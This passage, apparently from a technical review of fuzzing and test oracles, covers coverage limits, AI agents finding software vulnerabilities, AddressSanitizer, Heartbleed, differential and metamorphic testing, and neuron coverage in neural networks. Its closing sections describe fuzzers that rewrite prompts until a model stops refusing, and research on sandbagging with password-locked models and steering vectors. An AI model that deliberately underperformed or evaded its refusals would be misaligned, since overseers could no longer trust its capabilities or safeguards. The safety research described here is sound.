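
Better coverage would not have solved every problem. GitHub gives the example of a small web server in which a fuzzer had run one function 1,910 times without a failure. The function divides by 4,312 minus the amount of padding in a request, which the sender chooses, so it fails only if the padding is exactly 4,312. If the fuzzer had tried random 32-bit numbers, the chance of hitting that value in 1,910 runs would have been about one in 2.2 million.

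The queue that solved the "bad!" program can't help here. A request with a padding of 4,311 takes the same edges as one with a padding of 7, so the fuzzer discards it. Recording comparisons doesn't help either, because the function never compares the padding with anything.

In partition testing terms, all the inputs that reach a given line form one part, and covering the line means testing at least one of them. One test is enough only if all the inputs in the part behave alike. Hamlet and Taylor make the same objection to coverage-based methods in general, which divide the inputs on the assumption that each part is uniform and do not account for where failures are likely.

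GitHub's remedy is value coverage, in which the fuzzer keeps inputs that put a variable in a new range of values, even if they cover no new edge. Tracking every variable this way would produce far too many ranges, so someone has to choose the variables that matter. GitHub says this choice depends mostly on experience.

One example is a 16-year-old vulnerability in FFmpeg, a library that much of the world's video software relies on. Claude Mythos Preview, a language model from Anthropic, found it in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without catching the problem, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (April 2026). Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, explain that the line fails only when a single frame of video is cut into more than 65,000 slices, while real videos have a handful per frame.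 With that many slices, a counter reaches a number that the program also uses to mean "no slice here".

The five million runs were therefore very weak evidence that the line was correct, because nearly all of them probably used small slice numbers, with which the line could not fail. A fuzzer that starts from ordinary videos would have to add tens of thousands of slices to one frame, and the first few thousand would reach no new edges, so it would have no signal to keep adding them.

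Fuzzers miss some faults for more practical reasons. They usually limit the size of their inputs, often to about a megabyte, and stop each run after a fraction of a second. GitHub describes a fault in the library libxml2 that only an input of more than two gigabytes can trigger, and one in Poppler whose demonstration took 12 hours to run.

### AI agents that read the code

Since early 2026, language-model agents, which can run commands and act on the results, have found many faults that fuzzers had missed. In February, Carlini, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.6 a simulated computer with open-source projects and ordinary tools, including debuggers and fuzzers, but no special instructions for using the tools. They reported more than 500 high-severity vulnerabilities, some in projects that others had fuzzed for years.

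Carlini and colleagues give the example of GhostScript, a program that processes PDF files. The agent fuzzed it and found nothing of importance, then analysed the code, also without success. It then read the project's history of changes, found an earlier security fix, and looked for other places that called the same function but lacked the fix. It made a file that crashed the program at one of them. In another example, the image library CGIF relied on compressed data always being smaller than the original. This is nearly always true, but the compression method allows exceptions, and the agent worked out how to produce one. The researchers note that tests covering every line and every branch of CGIF could still have missed this fault, because triggering it takes a particular sequence of operations.

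The April work with Mythos Preview used a similar method. Carlini and colleagues essentially asked each agent to find a security vulnerability. The agent typically read the code, formed a hypothesis about what might be wrong, and ran the program to test it. Each agent focused on a different file to spread out the search. A model had first rated every file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain interesting bugs, and the agents started with the highest-rated files. In effect, this is partition testing weighted towards the parts thought most likely to contain bugs, with a model making that judgement. About a thousand runs on the operating system OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old fault.

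This weakens the argument from precedent, because the agents start from descriptions of what might go wrong. They come up with these descriptions for each program as they work, and they found faults that years of undirected search had missed. The comparison is not controlled, since nobody reports giving fuzzers an equal budget on the same code, but the result is hard to explain if lacking a hypothesis makes a search productive.

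Anthropic's agents, like the fuzzers, could recognise a fault when the program crashed or a sanitizer stopped it. Carlini and colleagues say they concentrated on memory errors partly because these are easy to verify, whereas a program with a logic error keeps working. The team sent the makers of Firefox 112 bugs found by Opus 4.6, and every one was real. Language models can easily invent plausible bugs, so the reports would have been much less useful without this check.

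A crash doesn't show how serious a bug is, so people had to judge that. For Mythos Preview, professional security contractors reviewed 198 reports by hand and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases. The results were less favorable in a larger sample. By 22 May, according to the first progress report on Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), reviewers had assessed 1,752 open-source findings that the model rated high or critical, with six outside firms doing most of the work. They judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be real, but only 1,094 (62.4%) to be high or critical. One likely reason for the false alarms is that the findings now included flaws that don't cause a crash, such as one in the cryptography library wolfSSL that would have let an attacker forge certificates.

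Checking had by then become slower than searching. Anthropic estimates that it had reported 530 high- or critical-severity bugs to open-source maintainers, of which 75 had been patched, and some maintainers had asked the company to send reports more slowly. Anthropic produced these figures about its own product, but the outside reviews and the patches make them more credible than a bare count of findings.

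Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) describes the Chrome team's system, built around Gemini models, which reads the browser's source code without running it. One early finding was a flaw more than 13 years old. An attacker who had already taken over one part of the browser could use it to trick the rest into reading files on the user's computer. A browser that reads the wrong file keeps working normally, so a fuzzer watching for crashes would probably not have reported the flaw.

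To recognise flaws like that, the system needs a description of what the browser should forbid. Google encourages its developers to write files that state which parts of Chrome may trust which others, and a separate "critic" agent reads those files. The system therefore relies on a specification again, though only a partial one. Another automated process handles incoming bug reports. It removes duplicates, looks for a demonstration of the bug and tries to reproduce it on the affected versions. Developers can overrule the severity rating.

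Chrome's two releases before the end of July contained fixes for 1,072 security bugs, more than the previous 23 releases combined. SecurityWeek's *Google AI Uncovers 13-Year-Old Chrome Flaw Amid Record Patching Pace* puts the total for the year at over 1,800. These figures count all fixes, not just those for bugs that Google's own system found, and outside researchers were also sending in far more reports than before.

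Google says fuzzing is still especially effective for bugs that arise from interactions between distant parts of the code, or from combinations of seemingly unrelated operations. *FuzzingBrain V2* (2026) describes a system that combines the two approaches, with agents marking suspicious points in the code and a coverage-guided fuzzer trying to trigger them. The system found 41 unknown vulnerabilities in 19 OSS-Fuzz projects, and the maintainers have confirmed 26 so far.

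Agents also miss bugs. *Agentic Fuzzing* (2026) describes a bug that Google's agent Big Sleep found in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. The same mistake was in another of V8's compilers, and it remained there until the paper's system, which searches for bugs similar to known ones, found it.

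## How a fuzzer recognises a fault

Testing a program requires a test oracle, which is a way to decide whether the program handled each input correctly. Fuzzers mostly rely on crashes, but some other oracles catch faults that don't cause a crash.

### How a test oracle can go wrong

The test oracle of Barr and colleagues is a function, *D*, that accepts or rejects a sequence of things that a tester does to a system and observes in response. The tester can supply an input file, change a configuration setting or change the contents of a database. The observations can include the printed output, the running time, the power consumption or the heat that the computer gives off. *D* may give no answer for some sequences, and testers must not mistake a missing answer for acceptance. In *The Matter of Heartbleed*, Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues describe making this mistake when they scanned the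 internet in 2014 for servers with a dangerous fault. Their scanner labelled every server safe until a test showed otherwise, so a server whose test ran out of time also counted as safe. After comparing repeated scans, they estimated that between 6.5% and 10.5% of the servers had wrongly been labelled safe.

An oracle that isn't sound misses faults, and one that isn't complete raises false alarms. The terms cause confusion because some people who build bug-finding tools use them differently. Wheeler (2014) explains in *How to Prevent the next Heartbleed* that they may call a tool sound if every bug it reports is real. Barr and colleagues call this property completeness.

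Some oracles are right only most of the time. Barr and colleagues therefore also define a probabilistic oracle, *D̃*, which returns a number between 0 and 1. It is probabilistically sound if, for every sequence *w*,

$$P(\tilde{D}(w) = 1) > \tfrac{1}{2} + \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; G(w),$$

where *G* is the imaginary oracle that is always right and ε is a margin large enough to matter. It is probabilistically complete if the implication runs the other way. The margin makes the oracle better than a coin toss, so a tester can consult it many times and take the majority verdict. If it is right 60% of the time, independently on each try, the majority of 101 tries is right about 98% of the time. Repetition doesn't help with a behaviour that the oracle misjudges every time.

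### Four sources of a verdict

Barr and colleagues sorted 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 into four groups.

| Kind of oracle | Where the verdict comes from | Example for the image parser | Publications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specified | An explicit statement of correct behaviour | Pixels 10, 20, 30 and 40 must give 25 | 317 |
| Derived | Another version, another run, or documents | A new release must give the same average as the old one | 245 |
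| Implicit | General knowledge about programs | The parser must not crash | 76 |
| Human judgement | A person who looks at the output | Somebody checks the number against the picture | 56 |

(The last group consists of work on how to cope when there is no automatic oracle.)

A specified oracle can check the most, but few programs have a formal specification, and those that exist quickly go out of date. A specification may also describe results too abstractly for a tester to compare them with the program's output.

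A person can judge many outputs that no automatic oracle covers, but only slowly, and random inputs make the work harder. Nonsensical text is good at reaching obscure parts of a program, but people take longer to understand it than realistic text. Afshan and others, in a study cited by Barr and colleagues, used a language model to steer the search for test inputs towards readable text, and people then judged the results faster and more accurately.

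For some programs, even an expert has no answer to compare with the output. Weyuker called these programs non-testable. People write them to find an answer that nobody knows yet, such as the outcome of a long simulation. She and Davis developed a kind of derived oracle as a remedy.

### A rule that covers nearly every input

An implicit oracle relies on general knowledge, such as the fact that a program is nearly always at fault if it writes past the end of a buffer (a block of memory set aside for data). According to Barr and colleagues, its critical feature is that it applies to nearly all programs without a formal specification or knowledge of the program's field. They explain that it suits fuzzing because its rule usually holds for all inputs, whereas an explicit specification tends to define the outputs for particular inputs.

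For example, if a fuzzer changes one pixel of the 2 × 2 image from 40 to 200, somebody has to calculate a new expected result (65), but the rule that the parser must not crash stays the same. Wheeler describes this as a trade in which fuzzing checks outputs much less precisely but makes it easy to try many more inputs.

Besides crashes, an implicit oracle can detect deadlock, in which two parts of a program wait for each other forever, and memory leaks, in which a program keeps memory that it no longer uses. Ricca and Tonella checked web applications for general defects, such as navigation problems and inconsistent links, and found anomalies or failures in 60% of the applications they studied.

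These rules have exceptions. Barr and colleagues point out that even a crash can be the desired behaviour, for instance in a system built to find crashes. Slow responses more often cause difficulty, because a delay that is abnormal for one program may be normal for another.

### How AddressSanitizer stops a program

Many memory errors break a general rule without crashing the program. Suppose the image parser didn't check that the file holds enough pixels. The fuzzer starts from the valid ten-byte file and changes the width from 2 to 200, so the file now claims 400 pixels but holds four. The program adds up the four real pixels and the next 396 bytes in memory, divides by 400 and prints the result. It usually then exits normally, so the fuzzer reports nothing. The fuzzer would produce a file like this about once in every five tries, since any increase in width or height will do.

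Sanitizers make such errors stop the program. The best known is AddressSanitizer, which Serebryany, Bruening and colleagues, in *AddressSanitizer*, presented in 2012. It works in four steps:

1. When the compiler translates the source code into a runnable program, it inserts a check before nearly every instruction that reads or writes memory.
2. One eighth of the program's address space becomes "shadow memory". Each shadow byte describes eight ordinary bytes. A 0 means that the program may use all eight, a number *k* from 1 to 7 means that it may use only the first *k*, and a negative number means that it may use none.
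3. Around each block of memory that the program requests, the tool adds guard zones and marks them as forbidden in the shadow memory.
4. When the program releases a block, the tool marks the whole block as forbidden and keeps it out of use for a while. If the program tries to use it again by mistake, the check notices.

Before an access to *n* bytes at address *a*, the inserted code looks up the shadow value *k* for that address. It stops the program if

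$$k \neq 0 \quad\text{and}\quad (a \bmod 8) + n > k.$$

If the parser keeps its ten-byte file in a block of exactly ten bytes, the first shadow byte is 0, the second is 2, and the ones after that are negative. Counting from zero, the four pixels are bytes 6 to 9. For byte 9, *k* is 2 and the sum is 1 + 1 = 2, so the program continues. For byte 10, which would be the fifth pixel, the sum is 2 + 1 = 3, so the program stops with an error report, which the fuzzer detects as a crash.

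In the original tests, the checks slowed a standard set of benchmark programs down by 73% on average and increased memory use about 3.4 times. Valgrind, an older tool that finds a somewhat different set of errors, slowed the same benchmarks down about twentyfold. A fuzzer that manages 500 runs per second without either tool would manage about 290 with these checks and 25 with Valgrind. *RangeSanitizer* (Gorter and Giuffrida, 2025) reduces the slowdown by checking a whole range of memory with one comparison. It slows a newer set of benchmarks down by 44% and lets a fuzzer get through up to 70% more inputs than with earlier sanitizers.

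In the first ten months of regular testing, AddressSanitizer detected over 300 previously unknown bugs in Chromium, the open-source browser on which Chrome is based, and in the libraries it uses. Of these, 210 were uses of memory that the program had already released. The reports came mainly from fuzzing and from ordinary runs of tests that Chromium's developers had already written. Serebryany and colleagues don't say how many bugs each source produced, but the existing tests exposed at least some of them without any new inputs. This is good evidence that recognising a fault matters as much as finding an input that triggers it.

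AddressSanitizer also misses some errors. If a program accesses an address far outside an object, it may skip the guard zone and land in another block that it is allowed to use. If it uses a block long after releasing it, the tool may have given that memory to something else. Serebryany and colleagues claim that the tool raises no false alarms, but they had to fix several kinds first. In one, the compiler combined two small reads into a larger one that ran past the end of an object, and the tool reported an error the programmer hadn't made. A few functions also read out-of-bounds memory on purpose, and programmers have to exempt them by hand. Chromium needed one such exemption.

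Other sanitizers check other rules in the same way. The documentation for LLVM's widely used fuzzer, *libFuzzer*, recommends MemorySanitizer for detecting reads of memory before anything has been stored there, and UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer for detecting operations that the C and C++ standards leave undefined, such as adding two signed integers whose sum is too large for their type.

### Heartbleed

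The most famous error of this kind is Heartbleed, a fault in the encryption library OpenSSL. An optional part of TLS, the protocol that encrypts web connections, lets either side check that the other is still there. One side sends a "heartbeat" message containing some data and its stated length, and the other sends the data back. OpenSSL never compared the stated length with the amount of data that had arrived. If an attacker sent five bytes and gave the length as 65,535, the server replied with the five bytes and roughly 65,000 more from its own memory, which could include passwords and private encryption keys.

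This is the same kind of missing check as in the parser, with much worse consequences. The faulty version of OpenSSL came out in March 2012, and the project disclosed the fault on 7 April 2014. Durumeric and colleagues estimated that between 24% and 55% of popular websites with encrypted connections were initially vulnerable.

Wheeler explains that fuzzers mostly missed Heartbleed because reading past the end of a buffer seldom crashes a program in normal conditions. He says ordinary tests missed it because developers mainly test that correct input gives correct output, and few of them try messages with a false length. Measuring coverage would not have helped either, because the fault was a missing check, and coverage tools can only point to existing code that the tests haven't reached.

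A specification-based test could have caught Heartbleed. The rules for heartbeat messages specify which malformed messages the receiver must reject, and Wheeler thinks a thorough set of tests with invalid values would have found the fault immediately. Durumeric and colleagues used a specified oracle when they searched for vulnerable servers. They sent a heartbeat with a length of zero and no padding, which a correct server has to ignore, and counted a server as vulnerable if it answered. They didn't need to read the server's private memory. Heartbleed differs from the image with no pixels, which the specification didn't cover.

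Two groups discovered the fault independently, less than two weeks apart. According to Wheeler, Neel Mehta and his team at Google found it in March 2014 while reviewing the source code. Engineers at the Finnish company Codenomicon found it in early April with a fuzzer they had built specifically for the protocol and recently extended.

A year later, Böck (2015), in *How Heartbleed could've been found*, tried to find the fault with general-purpose tools. He compiled the last vulnerable version of OpenSSL with AddressSanitizer and tested it with AFL. AFL supplies files, not network messages, so he wrote a small program that connects two copies of OpenSSL and replaces the first message with a file from AFL. AFL had no description of the protocol, but it recorded a crash after about six hours. The error report showed that the function for processing heartbeats had tried to read 32,768 bytes and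 had run past the end of a 17,736-byte block. Google's tutorial *Finding Heartbleed* now takes readers through the same exercise with a different fuzzer.

Böck knew there was a fault to find, though he says he avoided using specific knowledge of it as far as he reasonably could. He also doubts that AFL could easily have found it in 2014, when few people knew of the tool and he hadn't managed to combine it with AddressSanitizer. Zalewski (2015), replying to news of the experiment, wondered why nobody had done this with AFL earlier and whether the setup had been too counterintuitive. The experiment shows that a fuzzer with a sanitizer can find Heartbleed in hours, but not that it would have found the fault in time.

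Wheeler at first thought that even this combination would probably fail, because OpenSSL manages some of its memory itself. If a library requests one large block and divides it up internally, a sanitizer can place guard zones only around the large block, so it won't detect reads from one part into the next. He changed his mind after he and Chris Rohlf separately examined the code and found that OpenSSL did not divide blocks in this way.

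### Comparing one answer with another

Sanitizers don't catch the error in the parser that divides by width plus height, because the parser never touches forbidden memory. Derived oracles can catch such errors without anyone working out the correct answer. Davis and Weyuker proposed what they called a pseudo-oracle, a second version of the program that a different team writes independently, perhaps in another language. If the two versions give different answers to the same input, at least one is wrong.

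Differential testing looks for faults by comparing the results of several programs that should behave the same way. It suits compilers because several often exist for the same language. It also spares testers from predicting a compiler's output, which *A Survey on Metamorphic Testing* (Segura, Fraser and colleagues, 2016) describes as difficult and error-prone. Csmith, a tool from the University of Utah, generates random C programs. The tester compiles each one with several compilers, runs the results and compares the numbers they print. If three print 41 and the fourth prints 40, the fourth compiler is probably at fault, even though nothing has crashed and nobody knew the right answer in advance.

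Comparing compilers' outputs works only if each generated program has a single correct result. The C standard leaves the result of some operations undefined, so two correct compilers could give different results for them, which would be a false alarm. Csmith therefore has to generate programs that avoid these operations. The method also misses errors that all the compilers share.

Metamorphic testing, which T. Y. Chen and others introduced in 1998, needs only one version of the program. The tester runs the program on two related inputs and checks a relation between the outputs. Segura and colleagues use Google's search engine as an example. Nobody knows how many results a search ought to return, but adding a second word should not increase the number. A search for "metamorphic" returned about 4.2 million results and one for "metamorphic testing" returned 8,380, so the search engine passed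 this test.

For the image parser, a tester could double the width of an image by repeating every pixel, which should leave the average unchanged. Given a 10 × 10 image with an average of 100, the faulty version calculates 10,000 / 20 = 500. For the widened image it calculates 20,000 / 30, which is 666 in whole numbers, so the relation fails and reveals the fault. If the tester had shuffled the pixels instead, the faulty program would have printed 500 both times and passed. Good relations are hard to find, and Barr and colleagues report that people usually have to find them by hand.

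Testers can also derive an oracle from a program's past behaviour. In regression testing they compare a new version with the previous one, assuming the previous one was right. A tool called Daikon, by Ernst and others, starts with a list of possible rules, runs the program on many inputs and keeps the rules that no run has broken. If every image in those runs was less than 100 pixels wide, it could keep "the width is below 100" as a rule and later flag a valid image as a fault. People can review the rules and remove the bad ones, but Staats and others found that people misclassified half of the incorrect rules that Daikon had inferred from a set of Java programs.

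### Why a crash is a good signal

Compared with these alternatives, a crash has four properties that make it useful to a fuzzer:

1. **It holds across inputs.** The tester doesn't have to work out what should happen for each new file.
2. **It needs no knowledge of the program's purpose.** The same rule applies to an image parser and an encryption library.
3. **A machine can check it.** The operating system detects the crash while the fuzzer is running, so nobody has to look at runs in which nothing happened.
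4. **It rarely raises a false alarm.** A program that crashes on a strange file nearly always contains a mistake.

Metamorphic relations usually have the first and third properties but lack the second, because writing one requires understanding the program's subject, such as averages or search engines. Differential testing has the third property, and also the fourth if the generator avoids undefined operations, but it requires a second program with the same purpose. A human judge can handle unfamiliar inputs but lacks the third property.

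An oracle's false-alarm rate matters more as the number of runs grows. If one input in ten million exposes a fault, about four of a fuzzer's 43 million daily runs will expose one. An oracle that wrongly rejected one correct run in a million would add 43 false alarms, so fewer than one report in ten would be real. At one in a thousand, there would be 43,000 false alarms a day.

Somebody still had to decide that a C program must not read outside its own blocks of memory, and Serebryany and colleagues had to turn that decision into a check. But they needed to do it only once for all C and C++ programs, whereas the expected result of 25 applies to a single file. The rule specifies how programs in general should behave, so testers can use it without describing what a particular program is for.

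Crashes reveal almost nothing about logic errors, in which the program does the wrong thing without breaking any general rule. Wheeler describes one in Apple's software for encrypted connections, from the same year as Heartbleed. Websites prove their identity with digital certificates, and the software accepted certain kinds of invalid ones. A fuzzer that looks only for crashes could have supplied such a certificate repeatedly without detecting the fault, because the software would have carried on running normally. A tester who supplied one and knew that the software should reject it would have found the fault at once.

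The sensitivity of an oracle, meaning the share of real problems that it flags, therefore depends on the kind of problem. With a sanitizer, the crash is highly sensitive to reads just past the end of a buffer but misses almost all wrong averages and bad certificates. The fuzzer's own reports can't reveal this difference because they don't include the faults it misses. Researchers can use the four properties to compare signals proposed as equivalents of the crash in AI models, but they need a separate test to measure sensitivity.

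## Undirected search inside a neural network

An oracle can check only what a search finds. Researchers have searched neural networks without a list of faults to look for in three main ways. The first is to generate inputs guided by a coverage measure, much as AFL does with files. The second is to keep the input fixed and change the activations or the weights (the numerical settings a network learns in training). The third is to use sparse autoencoders to catalogue a model's features.

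| What researchers vary | What guides the search | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| The input | A measure of which neurons or activation patterns earlier inputs have reached | Inputs, some of which cause errors |
| The activations or weights | Nothing, or the size of the effect later in the network | Altered outputs and the changes that produced them |
| The texts that go through an autoencoder | Which features respond to which texts | A list of features with labels |

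### Neuron coverage

AFL's edge coverage is of little use on a neural network. An ordinary program takes different edges for different files because of its if-statements, but a network does almost the same multiplications and additions whatever the input. Odena and Goodfellow (2018) point out in *TensorFuzz* that different inputs will often run the same lines of code and take the same branches, even when the results differ in interesting ways.

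Pei and others proposed a substitute, neuron coverage, in *DeepXplore* (2017). A neuron is one unit of the network, which contributes one number to a layer's activations. It counts as covered once at least one test input pushes its value above a threshold *t*. If *N* is the set of all neurons, *T* is the set of test inputs, and out(*n*, *x*) is the value of neuron *n* on input *x*, scaled to lie between 0 and 1 within its layer, then

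$$\text{neuron coverage} = \frac{|\{n \in N : \text{out}(n,x) > t \text{ for some } x \in T\}|}{|N|}.$$

Suppose a layer has four neurons. One image gives them the values 1, 0.1, 0.3 and 0, and another gives them 1, 0.6, 0.2 and 0. With a threshold of 0.5, the two images together cover the first two neurons, so coverage is 50%. With a threshold of 0.25, they also cover the third neuron, so coverage is 75%.

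*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) likens neuron coverage to statement coverage, the share of a program's statements that the tests have run. The comparison is loose because a program either runs a statement or doesn't, while the tester has to choose the activation value above which a neuron counts as covered. Nothing in a network marks 0.25 or 0.5 as the point where a neuron starts doing something different.

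Neuron coverage varies a lot with the setup. According to *DeepXplore*, the 10,000 test images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, covered 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks. Odena and Goodfellow cite work by Sun and others in which 25 random images from the same collection covered nearly 100%. The networks differed, and the thresholds for counting a neuron as covered probably did too. If 25 ordinary images can bring coverage close to 100%, it can't guide a fuzzer for long, because further inputs can add almost nothing.

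*DeepXplore* takes several networks that do the same job and alters an input to make them disagree while also activating uncovered neurons. The user sets limits on the changes to keep the input realistic. Because a network's output usually changes smoothly with its input, the search can calculate which small changes would help, whereas AFL has to try changes to see which ones do. The disagreement between networks is the oracle, so this is differential testing. Pavlitskaya, Yıkmış and Zöllner (2022), in *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?*, say that the need for several networks with the same purpose prevents the method from scaling to the most advanced networks.

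### What TensorFuzz counted as a finding

Odena and Goodfellow modelled TensorFuzz directly on AFL and libFuzzer. Its loop goes like this:

1. Start with a few valid inputs, such as images of the right size.
2. Pick one, favouring those added most recently.
3. Change it at random. For an image, add a little noise to the pixels. For text, delete, insert or replace a character.
4. Run the network and record some of its activations, often only those of the last layer or the one before it.
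5. If these activations are far enough from all those recorded earlier, keep the input for further changes.
6. Separately, check whether the result meets a condition that the user has defined as a finding.

If *a*(*x*) is the list of recorded activations for input *x*, step 5 keeps *x* when

$$\min_{y \in \text{corpus}} \lVert a(x) - a(y) \rVert > L,$$

where the corpus is the set of inputs kept so far and *L* is a distance that the user chooses. If *L* is tiny, almost every input counts as new and the fuzzer gets no guidance.

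Odena and Goodfellow tried three conditions in step 6. One was numerical error, such as the "not a number" value that the floating-point image parser printed instead of crashing. TensorFuzz adds checks for such values, which work much like a sanitizer. The researchers trained a digit classifier with a deliberately unsafe formula in it. The classifier was 98% accurate, and no MNIST image triggered the error. The fuzzer found an input that did in each of ten runs. Random search found none in ten attempts of 100,000 samples each.

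They also looked for disagreements between a classifier that used 32-bit numbers and a 16-bit copy, which people make to save memory. The two gave the same answer on all 10,000 test images. The fuzzer could change each pixel by at most 0.4, and it found disagreements for 70% of the images it started from. With the same number of changes, random search found no new ones.

The last experiment used a small language model that had learned to write Shakespearean text one character at a time. The researchers drew up a list of ten forbidden words and fuzzed the opening text that the model had to continue. In 24 hours, TensorFuzz got the model to write six of the words and random search got it to write one. (Both also got it to repeat words too often, the other behaviour that the researchers had ruled out.)

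In Barr and colleagues' terms, these are an implicit, a derived and a specified oracle. The numerical check is the most similar to checking for a crash, since it works on any network and requires no knowledge of the network's purpose. But it detects only broken arithmetic, in this case a fault the researchers had planted, and a network can produce a harmful answer without any invalid numbers. Only one of the three experiments judged what a model wrote, and it relied on rules about what the model should not write.

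### Does more neuron coverage find more faults?

Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested this directly in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* They used adversarial examples, which are inputs with a change that a person would barely notice but that makes the network change its answer. They modified two standard methods for making these examples by adding a term that penalised uneven activity within a layer, which activates idle neurons and raises coverage. By varying the settings, they produced 2,095 test suites with over 200,000 images for eight networks, including two that steer cars. They then calculated how coverage correlated with three qualities of the suites.

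| Quality of the test suite | Strong positive correlations with coverage (of 64) | Negative correlations (of 64) |
|---|---|---|
| Finds inputs that fool the network | 2 | 33 |
| Contains natural-looking images | 1 | 44 |
| Draws a balanced range of answers | 3 | 21 |

They concluded that raising neuron coverage makes it harder to produce a good test suite, and they warn against using it as the goal of a search. They don't claim that the measure is useless, and they stress that they found a lack of correlation, which doesn't establish anything about causes. They also cite evidence that code coverage may not correlate with finding defects in ordinary programs, so the question remains open there too, despite the strong correlation that Böhme and others reported for C programs.

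According to *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019), adversarial examples turn up almost everywhere in the space that structural coverage criteria divide into parts, while natural inputs are sparse. The faults credited to high coverage in earlier work therefore more likely came from methods already designed to find adversarial examples.

Pavlitskaya and colleagues' experiment distinguishes the two explanations more clearly. They fuzzed a network that finds people in pictures of crowds. An altered picture counted as a bug if the network did much worse on it than on the original. In some runs, the picture also had to raise neuron coverage. They found several thousand bugs and retrained the network on them, which improved its precision by an average of 26% to 64%, depending on the kind of alteration. They found no evidence that the coverage requirement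 helped.

A test can reveal a fault in a line of code only if it runs that line, so code coverage is at least necessary for finding faults. Neuron coverage counts a neuron only when its activation exceeds a threshold. A neuron below the threshold often still contributes to the network's output, so a test can use a neuron that the measure doesn't count.

### Coverage measures for language models

Most of these studies used networks that process images. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, tested seven coverage measures on language models, including Meta's Llama-2 and Google's BERT. For classification tasks, they began with 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly. They then added either 5,000 slightly altered copies that the model still classified correctly, or 5,000 that it misclassified. A measure that tracks faults should rise clearly more with the misclassified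 copies.

The wrong answers added only 0.32% more coverage than the harmless changes. One measure counts the neurons that exceed their highest value on the training data. In models with Llama-2's general design, this measure rose by 21.8 percentage points with harmless changes and by 22.6 with wrong answers. Nearly all of the increase came from the texts being new.

Coverage did somewhat better as a guide. The team started a fuzzer from 1,000 texts and let it make 10,000 variants by swapping in synonyms, changing tenses and repeating words. With random changes, 1,589 variants made the model change its classification. When the fuzzer kept variants that raised any of three coverage measures, 2,045 did, 29% more. Using only one measure gave between 1,604 and 1,815. Ren and colleagues explain that a weak signal can add up over many rounds because the fuzzer discards unhelpful changes and builds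 on the rest. Counting a changed classification as an error assumes that a synonym or a new tense leaves the correct answer unchanged, a metamorphic relation that won't hold for every sentence.

Some newer measures fail in a more basic way. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) argue in *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”* that a coverage measure should never fall when someone adds a test, should not depend on the order of the tests, and should have a known maximum, so that testers can tell how much is left. One leading measure, based on how widely neurons' values spread, can fall when tests are added. If two tests give a neuron the values +10 and −10, the variance is 100, and two more tests with +5 and −5 reduce it to 62.5. The measure's designers tried to fix this by ignoring any test that lowers the figure, but that makes the result depend on order. Running the ±5 tests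 first gives 62.5, while running the ±10 tests first gives 100. In the experiments by Kim and colleagues, order alone reduced the measure by up to 10.42%.

They also object to the common practice of validating coverage measures by assuming that the more varied of two test suites should score higher. This objection weakens a favourable result from Ren and colleagues, who found that coverage ranked test suites by variety as expected in 44 of 56 cases.

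In safety testing, variety in activations can even be a distraction. *RACC* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured the coverage of sets of harmful requests, which testers use to check whether a model refuses. Plain neuron coverage was between 0.99 and 1.00 for one such set on all three models tested. Adding harmless requests raised the average of five neuron-level measures by 21.56% on one benchmark and 43.26% on another. Harmless requests produce new activations, but they don't help test whether a model refuses harmful ones.

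Their alternative measures coverage of a few directions related to safety. They take 100 harmful requests spread evenly over known categories, record the activations, and calculate the 64 directions along which these vary most. If *μ* is the average activation for the 100 requests and *v* is one of the directions, a new request *x* with activation *h*(*x*) scores

$$f(x) = v \cdot (h(x) - \mu).$$

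In the simplest version, a direction counts as covered once some request scores above a threshold. Adding harmless requests raised the combined score by only 0.76% on the first benchmark, while adding requests that had bypassed the model's refusals raised it considerably.

The improvement comes from a list of dangers. Wei and colleagues choose the 100 requests to represent the harms that they want to test for. The measure can reward unusual combinations of those harms, but it can't show that a search is approaching a danger unlike any of them. (Other fuzzers rewrite prompts automatically until a model stops refusing, and they also need a description of what the model should refuse.)

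### Adding noise to activations and weights

Safety researchers who fuzz a model by adding noise to its activations or weights hope to expose abilities the model may be hiding. A model that hides an ability must be able to work out the right answer and then do something extra to avoid giving it. Noise might disrupt that extra step before it damages the ability.

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance. To study it, researchers often train password-locked models, which solve problems well only if the prompt contains a certain password. Because the researchers planted this behaviour, they know what there is to find. In 2024, Tice and others partly unlocked such models by adding noise to the weights.

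Random noise in activations has a geometric handicap. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, represents each token with 3,584 numbers at every layer. If a vector of length *R* points in a random direction in a space with *d* dimensions, the part of it that lies along any one given direction is typically about

$$\frac{R}{\sqrt{d}} = \frac{R}{\sqrt{3584}} \approx \frac{R}{60}.$$

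Suppose a push of length 10 along one particular direction would reveal a secret. A typical random vector would need a length of about 600 to supply that push, and its components in the other 3,583 dimensions would probably ruin the text. Trying 100 random vectors and using the best one helps only a little, because the best vector of length *R* pushes only about *R*/24 along that direction. Noise is more promising if many directions would work.

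### Searching for vectors with large effects

MELBO, short for "mechanistically eliciting latent behaviors", replaces the random vector with one that has a large effect. It works as follows:

1. Choose one or more prompts, an early layer and a later layer.
2. Add a vector *θ* of fixed length *R* to the activations at the early layer.
3. Measure how far the activations at the later layer move from their normal values.
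4. Adjust *θ*, without changing its length, to make that movement larger, and repeat until it stops growing.
5. Look for another vector in the same way, but require it to be at right angles to those already found.
6. Let the model continue the prompts with each vector in turn, and read the results.

In simplified form, if *z*(*x*, *θ*) stands for the later layer's activations on prompt *x*, the method looks for the vector that maximises

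$$\sum_{x} \lVert z(x,\theta) - z(x,0) \rVert \quad \text{with } \lVert \theta \rVert = R.$$

The formula relies on the guess that a vector with a large effect on later layers acts on something the network uses. It doesn't specify harm, secrets or any particular behaviour. The length *R* matters because a vector that is too short changes nothing and one that is too long produces nonsense.

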